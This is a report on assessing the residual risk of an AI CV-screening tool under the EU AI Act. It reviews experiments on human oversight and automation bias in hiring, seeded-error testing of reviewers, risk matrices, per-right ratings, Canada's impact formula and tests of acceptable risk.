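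*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how biased recommendations affect which job applicants people choose. The researchers recruited people in the US through an online platform and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were similarly qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that selected that candidate.

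For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. The researchers also simulated a milder bias, based on how real language models had ranked CVs, and participants' choices matched the AI's rate of preference almost exactly. In some conditions, even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted towards them.

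Without AI advice, participants favoured the non-white candidates in about 51% of decisions on well-paid jobs. When the AI recommended the white candidates, they did so in only about 10%, or about a fifth as often. If recruiters likewise caught only a fifth of the CV tool's errors among the rejections they reviewed, reviewing 20% of rejections would remove about 4% of the wrongful ones instead of 10%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI to break a tie, whereas a recruiter may notice that a rejected applicant is clearly better than someone on the shortlist.

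*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game that measured trustworthiness, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a person they chose had done.

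One group of 460 participants decided without AI advice. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The generic group still followed its AI's advice as often as the fair group followed theirs.

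Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. But the professionals followed the advice only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although following either AI would have earned most of them more money.

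Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This seems to conflict with the US experiment, but the tasks differed. The European professionals compared applicants who varied in age, education and income, and had their own preferences about those characteristics. In both experiments, people could reject biased advice, but the bias still affected their choices. An assessor can't assume that recruiters who often overrule a tool are overruling its mistakes.

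Evidence from a working recruitment service is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could examine the list or search the database instead. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender.

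The researchers reported women's selection rate as a fraction of men's. For the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters examined the list, this ratio was 0.710 among the software's top recommendations, 0.791 among the candidates recruiters chose from the list, and 0.854 once recruiters had added people from their own searches. Reviewing the list therefore closed a little over a quarter of the gap between women's and men's rates, and reviewing and searching together closed about half. When recruiters skipped the list, the ratio was 0.813.

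These ratios don't measure how many errors the recruiters corrected, because Jobindex doesn't know which of the people it contacted got the job. Recruiters also chose when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy looked, so the difference between those who used it and those who didn't may have other causes. But the results suggest the design of the work matters. Jobindex recruiters looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and could find candidates the software had missed, which a recruiter who sees only the CV tool's shortlist can't do.

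Better software won't necessarily make reviewers more useful. Kaya and Bogers cite earlier research by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions dermatologists whose accuracy fell when an AI showed them a wrong answer. For the CV tool, assuming that recruiters notice half of the errors looks optimistic until the employer has measured how many they notice.

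### Can oversight make things worse?

The scholar Ben Green criticises government policies that permit the use of an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green finds that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because officials and the public believe that someone is catching the errors. They also shift blame from the people who built or bought the system to the person overseeing it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a say.

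Walter (2023) similarly argues in a policy brief on the AI Act that humans should monitor AI only where there is proof that human monitoring prevents harm in the case at hand. Walter cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations.

One objection is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, a legal article on the AI Act, connects it with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A recruiter can listen to an applicant with an unusual history and answer for the decision, but this supports oversight only if the recruiter has real influence on the result. Someone who approves 300 rejections an hour can't show much empathy and shouldn't be blamed for the decisions.

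A more practical reply is that the failures come from bad working conditions, which employers can improve. The best-tested improvements are changes to the interface. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people like these designs less than easier ones. Recruiters would therefore probably switch the feature off if they could.

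Making corrections easy also seems to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. A recruiter who can accept an AI's rejection of a candidate with one click, but must fill in a form to reverse it, will probably reverse few rejections.

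Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the AI rejects an applicant for having "no welding certificate", a recruiter can check that against the CV in seconds, whereas "weak overall match" gives the recruiter nothing to check. The European professionals saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the generic AI still influenced them.

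The evidence for training is weaker. Some of the US participants took a test of unconscious bias, like those in workplace courses, before they chose candidates. Their choices of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes shifted by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Prior experience of hiring made no clear difference either. Neither experiment tested practice on cases the AI gets wrong. Such practice may work better than general warnings, because people's first experiences with a system strongly influence how they use it later.

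More time and lighter workloads are plausible remedies, but these experiments didn't test them. All the US participants had the same four minutes. At Jobindex, the ratio rose from 0.734 for CVs that recruiters saw in search results to 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for the people they contacted. This is consistent with careful reading being fairer. The researchers suspect that busy periods explain some of the variation between months, but they ran no experiment to separate the effect of time from that of harder vacancies.

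Giving reviewers more authority could help or harm. The European professionals could overrule the AI at any time, and some did so to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to overrule an AI and feedback on whether they had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, recommends both, but the experiment did not test either.

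Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly to oversight that nobody has measured. Reviewers can still be useful, since some interface changes reduce over-reliance. But a provider that does not know how many errors its customers' reviewers catch has little basis for concluding that oversight substantially reduces risk.

### Measuring reviewers

In hiring, even defining an error is hard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving a machine biased a reviewer requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. It also raises the question of whether the deployer's reviewer must accept the provider's idea of fairness. If the CV company and the employer disagree about how to treat career breaks, they will also disagree about whether a reviewer who overrules the tool on that point has corrected a mistake or made one.

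An employer can solve part of this problem by seeding the review pile with test errors. It takes CVs from candidates whom experienced recruiters have already agreed are qualified, marks them as rejected, and counts how many of these rejections the reviewers reverse. It should also include some correct rejections, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If they catch 10 of 20, the range is roughly 30% to 70%.

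Seeded errors may be more obvious than natural ones, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that tests that use them can overstate how many errors reviewers detect. People also tend to overlook things they rarely find, so if a system errs only once in a thousand cases, frequent test errors would keep reviewers more alert than usual. This matters less for the CV tool, because nearly one in five of the CVs it rejects comes from a qualified applicant. The employer can partly check for both problems by asking a second recruiter, who hasn't seen the scores or the first decision, to re-read some of the real cases.

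### A plan that someone can check

"A human reviews the tool's decisions" is not a checkable plan, because it would be true of a recruiter who glanced at one CV a year. The CV company and the employer could agree on this instead:

| Question | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Two trained recruiters who have no target for filling posts quickly |
| Which cases? | A random 20% of rejections, about 51 a week |
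| With what information? | The full CV and job description, with the tool's score hidden until the recruiter has recorded a decision |
| How fast? | Within five working days, before the applicant receives a rejection, and no more than 15 CVs an hour |
| With what power? | To add anyone to the shortlist without a manager's approval, and to suspend the tool |
| How do they measure performance? | 100 seeded errors and 100 correct rejections a year, with results by sex and age group |

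At 15 CVs an hour, the review takes about three and a half hours a week. An inspector could compare that figure with the recruiters' timesheets and check the logs to see whether the recruiters recorded their decisions before seeing the scores. The limit of 15 is a guess, and the employer should lower it if the tests show that reviewers need more time.

The plan should also state what happens if the results are poor. If reviewers catch only 30 of the 100 seeded errors, the review removes about 6% of wrongful rejections. If the employer also reviews only 5% of rejections during a busy season, that share falls to 1.5% for the season. The company would then have to correct its risk estimate and might need to change the tool itself.

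## How is residual risk worked out?

The recruiters' review of rejected CVs is one of several controls that the CV company and the employer can combine. To work out the residual risk, an assessor estimates how much harm each control prevents, checks whether the controls depend on one another, and expresses the remaining risk as a number, a grade or a written judgement. The EU AI Act requires the company to judge that risk but doesn't say how to calculate it. The European Commission hasn't presented a method either, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026).

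### The order of controls

Article 9(5) of the Act follows Guide 51's order of design changes first, then safeguards, then information, and adds training for deployers where appropriate. These controls act at different points between the hazard and the harm. For the CV tool, the hazardous situation is a low score for a qualified applicant, and the harm is that the applicant loses the chance of a job. Without any checks, the employer would wrongly reject about 2,560 of the 6,400 qualified applicants each year, or 40%.

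A design change lowers the probability of the hazardous situation. Suppose the company retrained the tool to ignore career breaks, and this cut the share of qualified applicants with low scores from 40% to 30%. A safeguard such as the recruiters' review makes a low score less likely to end in a rejection, without changing the score itself. The planned review catches a tenth of the errors, so with the current tool the probability of a qualified applicant being rejected because of a low score is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, which amounts to 2,304 people a year. With the retrained tool it would be 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, or 1,728 people a year.

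Training can make a safeguard work better. It might help recruiters recognise good applicants with unusual CVs and so catch a larger share of errors, but it would not help in a week when the employer cancelled the review.

Some controls make the harm less severe. If the employer deletes each applicant's score once it has filled the vacancy, a wrongly scored applicant loses one job, whereas a stored score could harm later applications too. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, treats mitigation as lowering only the likelihood of an impact. An assessor can fit the deletion into that view by listing "loses one job" and "loses many jobs" as separate harms and lowering the probability of the worse one. But the assessor must not then lower the severity as well, because that would count the deletion twice.

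### Controls that fail together

Suppose the employer asks a second recruiter to re-read every CV that the first one has re-read, and each of them notices half of the wrongful rejections. It is tempting to multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and conclude that they will miss only 25% between them. That is correct only if the second recruiter is just as likely to notice an error that the first one missed as any other error. The general formula is:

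P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the wrongful rejections are obvious, such as a CV whose format the software misread, and each recruiter notices 90% of those. The other half involve applicants with unconventional careers, and each recruiter notices only 10%. Each recruiter notices half of the errors overall, but together they miss 1% of the obvious errors and 81% of the difficult ones, which averages 41%. Adding the second recruiter therefore raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 59%, rather than to the 75% that would result if all errors were equally easy to notice.

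Two controls can also fail together for the same reason. A busy season leaves both recruiters less time to read, and if both can see the tool's score, the same low number may mislead both. A second control adds less the more it has in common with the first. A second reviewer who uses different information, such as a short work test, would probably help more than another recruiter reading the same CV.

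The same problem affects the figure of 1,728 for the retrained tool. If retraining mainly removed the errors that recruiters find easy to spot, the review would catch less than a tenth of the errors that remained. The company should therefore measure the controls together, by running test CVs through the retrained tool and the review and counting how many qualified applicants are still rejected.

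### Expected harm

The most direct way to express residual risk is to multiply the probability of each harm by its severity and add up the results:

expected harm = Σ (probability × severity)

When a harm can happen to many people, the assessor uses the expected number of people harmed instead of the probability. The table applies this to three harms from the CV tool after the review. The severity weights are invented and use one wrongful rejection as the unit.

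| Harm in one year | Expected number of people | Severity weight | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A qualified applicant loses the chance of a job | 2,304 | 1 | 2,304 |
| A leak exposes an applicant's data | 180 (a 1% chance of a leak affecting all 18,000) | 0.5 | 90 |
| A violent former partner finds an applicant's address in the leak and kills them | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2,395 |

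Nearly all of the total comes from wrongful rejections, so it depends heavily on the estimate of how many the review catches. Recruiters notice half of the errors in the CVs they re-read, but they re-read only a fifth of the rejected CVs. An assessor who forgets the second figure will assume that oversight removes 50% of wrongful rejections and report 1,280 instead of 2,304, leaving out 1,024 people who are still wrongly rejected.

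Even the correct calculation is imprecise. If the seeded tests show a catch rate between 40% and 60%, between about 2,250 and 2,355 wrongful rejections remain after the review. The audit covered only a tenth of the applications, so from sampling error alone, the number of wrongful rejections before the review could be anywhere from about 2,300 to 2,800. That spread of about 500 is larger than the 256 wrongful rejections the review corrects. The assessor should report a range and show which figures were measured and which were guessed.

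A more basic weakness is that a rare catastrophe and a common nuisance count equally in the sum if their products are equal. The killing contributes 1 to a total of 2,395, so an assessor working down the list by expected harm would reach it last. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk. Few people would ignore a possible death on that basis, especially if the company could prevent it cheaply by not storing addresses.

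### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid the arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a grade, often shown in green, yellow or red. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis typically has three to eight bands. Assessors place a risk in its cell and read off the grade. Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that they often do this again after adding a control, to show that the control has worked. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes the popularity of risk matrices to their simplicity, their traffic-light colours and the fact that they need little or no data.

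Bands often increase by a factor of ten, so one grid can cover both rare and common events. Suppose the CV company's fourth likelihood band runs from 1,000 to 9,999 people a year. The original 2,560 wrongful rejections, the 2,304 left after the review and the assessor's mistaken figure of 1,280 all fall in that band, so the grid shows neither the review's effect nor the mistake. A smaller employer with 7,200 applications would start with 1,024 wrongful rejections, and the same review would reduce them to about 922. That moves the risk down a band, although the review is no more effective. When both axes use such bands, the Ministry of Defence calculates that risks within one cell can differ by a factor of 100.

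A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Take one with five equal bands from 0 to 1 on each axis, numbered 1 to 5, in which the score is the product of the two band numbers:

| | Probability | Severity | Matrix score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.39 (band 2) | 0.39 (band 2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.152 |
| Risk B | 0.21 (band 2) | 0.41 (band 3) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.086 |

Risk B has the higher score, but risk A's expected harm is more than three-quarters larger. Both probabilities fall in the same band, so the score doesn't reflect the large difference between them, while a small difference in severity crosses a band boundary and raises B's score. The band numbers only rank the bands, so multiplying them gives a score that looks precise but has no clear meaning.

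In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. When the more severe hazards are less frequent, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than picking at random.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) uses a grid of four cells to explain how a risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. Hazards that are low on both axes are graded low risk, those high on only one are medium, and those high on both are high. Suppose that frequency = 0.75 − severity, that "high" on either axis begins at 0.5, and that risk is severity multiplied by frequency. A hazard with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.40, so it is graded low, with a risk of 0.14. One with severity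 0.10 has frequency 0.65, so it is graded medium, but its risk is only 0.065. All the medium hazards on this line have risks of 0.125 or less, and all the low ones have risks above that, so a manager who dealt with the medium hazards first would be treating the smaller risks first.

This pattern is common in practice because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents, which makes those accidents rare. Vatanpour and colleagues therefore tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian reports from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The low grade covered a thousandfold range of risks, from 0.003 to 3, but every infection graded medium still had a higher risk than every infection graded low. The matrix misordered risks only after the researchers added invented cases that fitted the trend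 in the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were graded medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was graded low.

Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them. Filling one in gets staff to discuss what could go wrong and how well prepared they are. One remedy, which the Canadian province of Alberta uses for drinking water, is to give each risk numerical scores for frequency and consequence, then multiply them to determine its place in the grid. This probably avoids the worst reversals if the scores are sound.

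This defence of matrices is convincing for sorting a long list of hazards. If the CV company has identified forty, a matrix is a quick way to choose the ten that need proper analysis. The defence is much less convincing for residual risk, where the assessor needs to know whether a particular control reduced the risk enough. The Ministry of Defence likewise advises against using a matrix to check whether a system has met a numerical target, or as the only method for complex or high-consequence issues.

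People can also distort a matrix, deliberately or not. The Ministry of Defence describes "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one accident into several, each with a lower apparent risk. The CV company could replace "qualified applicant rejected" with separate entries for career breaks, foreign degrees, unusual job titles and misread files. If each entry covered fewer than 1,000 people, all four would fall into a lower band. Experts who know the grid may choose estimates that keep a risk out of the cells that senior managers examine. *Risk management*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, reviews 30 petroleum-engineering papers and describes another known fault, centering bias, which is a tendency to avoid the extreme grades.

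### A separate rating for each right

Mantelero, a law scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, designed a method specifically for fundamental rights. The assessor rates the risk to each affected right separately as low, medium, high or very high. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the rating depends on how probable the harm is, how many people it could affect, how serious it would be, and how hard it would be to remedy. The assessor combines these factors in four-by-four grids to reach the rating for each right. The ratings are not combined into a total, and a good result for one right can't offset a bad result for another.

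For the CV tool, the assessor might rate the risk to non-discrimination as very high, and the risks to data protection, freedom of expression and access to documents as low. On a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), these ratings would average 1.75, which rounds to 2, or medium. The company could lower the average further by including more rights that the tool hardly affects. If each right is rated separately, the very high risk of discrimination remains visible and the company has to deal with it.

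The separate ratings are less helpful when a control protects one right at the expense of another. If the company collects data on applicants' ethnicity to test for bias, the risk of discrimination may fall from very high to high while the risk to data protection rises from low to medium. The method has no formula for weighing one risk against the other, so the company has to justify its choice in words. That is reasonable, since any formula would be as open to dispute as the choice. As with other matrices, a control that helps 256 people may also leave every label unchanged, so the assessor should record the number of people beside the label.

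The Catalan Data Protection Authority adopted the method for a model it presented in January 2025. The model's developers tried it on real cases in education, worker management, health care and welfare, according to the Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025). The authority reported in its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) that the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities had adopted it too. Mantelero also wrote a version for the European Commission's research directorate to help applicants for research funding. That version, dated May 2026, is expressly not official EU guidance.

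These trials show that organisations can complete the assessment without excessive effort, but they do not show that two teams would give the same ratings. Mantelero said in an interview with the Catalan Data Protection Authority that the result will always depend on the expert's skill and judgement.

Other methods use numerical scores. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) combines a questionnaire about the system with a matrix of severity and probability to calculate a score for each right, and demonstrates the method on LoanLens, a credit-scoring system. Because each right has its own score, a bank could see that a change had improved privacy but weakened protection against discrimination. Scores also make it easier to follow one system over time, although a small change may reflect only a different assessor's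 opinion.

### Canada's formula

Canadian federal departments must score their automated decision systems with a public formula. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk answers produce a raw impact score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score to get the current score. Otherwise, the current score equals the raw score.

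The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, or 53% of 169, which puts it at Level III. The deduction requires at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6, so a mitigation score of 61 doesn't qualify. A score of 62 would lower the current score to 76.5, or 45%, and put the system at Level II. The level determines the department's duties, including the type of peer review and how far people must be involved in decisions.

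Mantelero criticises the formula because nobody has explained why the threshold is 80% or the deduction 15%. A department with many weak safeguards can qualify for the deduction, while one safeguard that prevents nearly all of a harm may not be enough. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 for a system that manages a claims workload. The current score was still 30, so the safeguards evidently led to no deduction, though the department used an earlier version of the tool.

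A more serious problem is that the instructions require departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for questions about risk, it means that a department that knows little about its system can end up with a lower impact level than one that has investigated its system.

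The formula has advantages. Departments must publish their results, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The 15% cap on the deduction also limits the effect of exaggerated claims about safeguards. An assessor who believed that human oversight removed half the risk could not halve the score. But the score is a crude measure of residual risk, and is better understood as a way of deciding how much scrutiny a system needs.

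### Choosing the event, the unit and the order

Two honest assessors can report very different risks from the same data. Gasiola and colleagues trace this to the Act's definition of risk, which does not specify what "probability", "severity" and "combination" mean.

The probability of harm depends on which event the assessor chooses. After the review, the chance that any one application ends in a wrongful rejection is 2,304 ÷ 18,000, or 12.8%. The chance that a qualified applicant is wrongly rejected is 36%. The chance that the employer wrongly rejects at least one person during the year is practically 100%. All three figures are correct, but a company that wanted its tool to look safe would report the first.

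Assessors have even more discretion when estimating the probability of harms that nobody has yet observed. If the CV company has never had a data leak, an assessor who relies only on the company's records will put the probability at zero. Another might start from the rate at similar companies, and a cautious one would use the upper end of the plausible range. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the first approach rewards companies for collecting little data, because a harm that nobody looks for never appears in the records.

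Measuring severity requires a unit, and money is the usual choice. If the company measured a wrongful rejection by the salary the applicant lost, a rejection for a job paying €80,000 would count more than three times as much as one for a job paying €25,000. The company could then reduce its measured risk by concentrating on preventing errors that affect managers and neglecting those that affect cleaners. Counting each lost opportunity equally avoids this, but ignores that a wrongful rejection can do more harm to someone with no savings.

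The result also depends on whether the assessor considers severity or probability first. In a severity-first assessment, the assessor sets a severity threshold and investigates the probability only of harms above it. The possible killing would pass that threshold, but an assessor who screened by probability first would discard it. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach. It bans some practices because of how badly they interfere with rights, without first requiring an estimate of how often harm would follow. Only at a later stage can providers use low probability to argue that a listed system isn't high-risk.

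That argument is mainly about how the Act sorts systems into levels of risk, and Article 9 does not require assessors to consider severity before probability when calculating residual risk. Starting with severity is still a sensible precaution, because probabilities are usually the least reliable figures in the assessment. But a threshold based on harm to one person could screen out small harms that affect thousands. Before discarding a harm, the assessor should therefore consider how many people it would affect, as HUDERIA does by including scale in severity.

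Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation gives the most convenient answer. They mainly worry that providers will do this to escape the high-risk category, but providers have the same incentive when they work out residual risk. They argue from incentives and give no evidence of how often companies do this. The argument is still plausible, because a company can defend each choice separately, and an inspector who sees only the final figure can't tell what the alternatives would have produced. For probability, they suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations. The CV company could also write down its events, units and method before it sees the results, in the same plan as its acceptability criteria.

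### Can anyone score a right?

Some legal scholars object to scoring risks to fundamental rights at all. They argue that a fundamental right limits what others may do to a person, while a score implies that enough benefit elsewhere can justify violating it, so measuring the value of a right is a contradiction. Gasiola and colleagues associate this view with Yeung and Bygrave, among others. The Commission wrote in its 2021 impact assessment for the Act that it couldn't quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

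Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already measure how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate. Courts also award damages, as in *Bindl v Commission*, where an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Where money isn't a suitable measure for a right, Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences from less to more serious.

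The damages are weak evidence, because paying compensation after a violation doesn't entitle an organisation to commit one. The argument from ranking is stronger, because most people would agree that rejecting someone because of their ethnicity is worse than storing their CV for a month too long, even if they can't say how many times worse. But a ranking doesn't justify adding or multiplying the ranks, so this argument supports Mantelero's labels better than it supports a total score.

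The objection also doesn't apply to counting. The figure of 2,304 is the number of qualified people who lose an opportunity, and it puts no value on the right to equal treatment. Without it, the company couldn't tell whether its controls worked. For the absolute rights that the draft European standard recognises, a count would show how many violations remained, but even a low count could not make them permissible.

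*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a qualitative alternative to scoring. The assessor describes a general use, such as hiring, and then more specific scenarios, such as hiring delivery drivers. For each, the assessor asks which rights the system promotes or harms and which should take priority. The conclusions are "defeasible", meaning that new facts can overturn them. For example, an assessor might accept a tool for ranking office applicants but reject it for ranking drivers after learning that it rewards good writing. This method is closer to how lawyers reason, and it explains a decision better than a score does. However, it still needs figures on how often each scenario occurs, and the formal model that would help people apply it consistently is left to future work.

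### The overall residual risk

A list of acceptable risks doesn't show how they add up across the whole system, which the Act also requires the company to judge. If a system has twenty independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

An assessor can't use a risk matrix to add individual risks into an overall one. According to the ISO guidance that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. The assessor can add expected harms, but only if every harm is measured in the same unit.

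Shared causes change the calculation again. If one stolen administrator password could trigger all twenty accidents, the chance of having any accident might be as low as 1%, but all twenty would happen together. The expected number of accidents is the same whether or not they share a cause, but an organisation that can cope with one accident at a time might be overwhelmed by twenty. The assessor should therefore look for passwords, data sources and staff on which several controls depend. In the CV tool's oversight plan, the same two recruiters carry out every review, so no reviews take place if both are ill.

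Harms can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose qualified applicants each apply for similar jobs at five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 40% of them. If the employers' mistakes were independent, about 1% of the applicants would be rejected by all five. If all five used the CV tool with the same settings, it might make the same mistake about the same person every time, and as many as 40% could be rejected by all five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, and an employer sees only its own applicants, so the CV company is in the best position to find this risk, by testing how often its tool rejects the same qualified people across different customers' vacancies.

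## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

After the recruiters' review, the employer still wrongly rejects 36% of qualified applicants, or about 2,304 people a year. No calculation can show whether that is few enough for the company to keep selling its tool. Under the EU AI Act, the company itself usually makes that decision.

### What the law leaves open

Article 9(5) of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges this or what level of risk is acceptable. Since Article 9 is a duty on providers, they make the first judgement. The CV tool needs no outside assessment, so no one else has to agree with the provider's judgement before the tool is sold.

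EU legislators made part of the decision in advance. As Gasiola and colleagues describe, the legislators and the Commission assessed risks in the abstract when they sorted AI systems into risk levels. By regulating CV tools instead of banning them, they accepted that companies may sell them, but they didn't decide that any particular tool is good enough. A national authority can also intervene later under Article 82, by ordering corrective measures even for a system that complies with the Act, if the system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

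The draft standard, prEN 18228, also leaves the level of acceptable risk to the provider. The contents list published by iTeh Standards has headings for a management policy on acceptability criteria, a process for setting criteria for individual risks, and a process for setting criteria for the overall risk. Two annexes cover criteria for fundamental rights and the evidence behind criteria, but both are informative, so they contain no requirements.

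The criteria must be objective, but an objective criterion can still be lenient. The company could set a limit of 40% or 5% on the share of qualified applicants that the tool and its review reject. Both limits are objective, because two auditors with the same data would agree on whether the company meets them. The company would meet only the 40% limit, and the draft gives no reason to prefer either. Two competitors could follow the same standard and sell tools with very different error rates. An inspector could check that each company had set its criterion in advance and applied it, but would have little basis for calling the level wrong.

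Official guidance doesn't yet cover this question. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal only with which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the duties that apply to them is still to come, according to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. In their hiring checklist, Punzi and colleagues ask the provider, "How do you define 'acceptable residual risk'?"

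### Six tests for the CV tool

Safety law and engineering offer several possible answers. To compare them, suppose the company and the employer could add three more measures, one after another. The yearly costs and effects are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Wrongful rejections prevented | Wrongful rejections left | Cost of preventing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current review only | – | – | 2,304 | – |
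| Retrain the tool to ignore career breaks | €60,000 | 576 | 1,728 | €104 |
| Give everyone still rejected a short work test | €400,000 | 400 | 1,328 | €1,000 |
| Interview everyone still rejected | €3,000,000 | 600 | 728 | €5,000 |

Some of the tests also need a value for the harm. Suppose a wrongly rejected applicant would have had a 1 in 20 chance of getting a job worth €10,000 more to them than their next-best option. Their expected loss is 0.05 × €10,000 = €500.

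| Test | When the company may stop | Wrongful rejections left |
|---|---|---|
| As far as possible | When no further measure would reduce the risk, whatever the cost | 728 or fewer |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | When the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents | 1,328 |
| Cost against benefit | When the next measure would cost more than the harm it prevents | 1,728 |
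| State of the art | When the tool matches generally accepted good practice | 1,728 if competing tools already ignore career breaks, otherwise 2,304 |
| Human process replaced | When the tool does no more harm than recruiters would | 2,304 if recruiters would wrongly reject 45% of qualified applicants |
| Limits that no benefit can outweigh | When no forbidden harm remains | No fixed number |

A requirement to reduce risk as far as possible has no clear stopping point, because the employer could hold second interviews after the first. Article 9(3) would let the company stop earlier, because it covers only the risks the company can reasonably reduce itself. The company could build a work test into its product, but it can't interview the employer's applicants.

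The work test costs €400,000 and prevents €200,000 of harm, so it fails the cost–benefit test. ALARP would arguably still require it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. The interviews cost ten times the harm they prevent, which probably is grossly disproportionate. Both conclusions depend on valuing a lost chance at €500. At €1,500, the work test would pass the cost–benefit test as well.

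A provider can also compare the whole system's benefits with all the remaining risk. Ferrigno and colleagues treat this as a qualitative judgement that depends on the context and on the values of the people involved. Even after retraining, the CV tool's 1,728 wrongful rejections at €500 each come to €864,000, while the 600 hours of recruiters' time it saves, at €40 an hour, are worth only €24,000. But this comparison assumes that nobody would be wrongly rejected without the tool.

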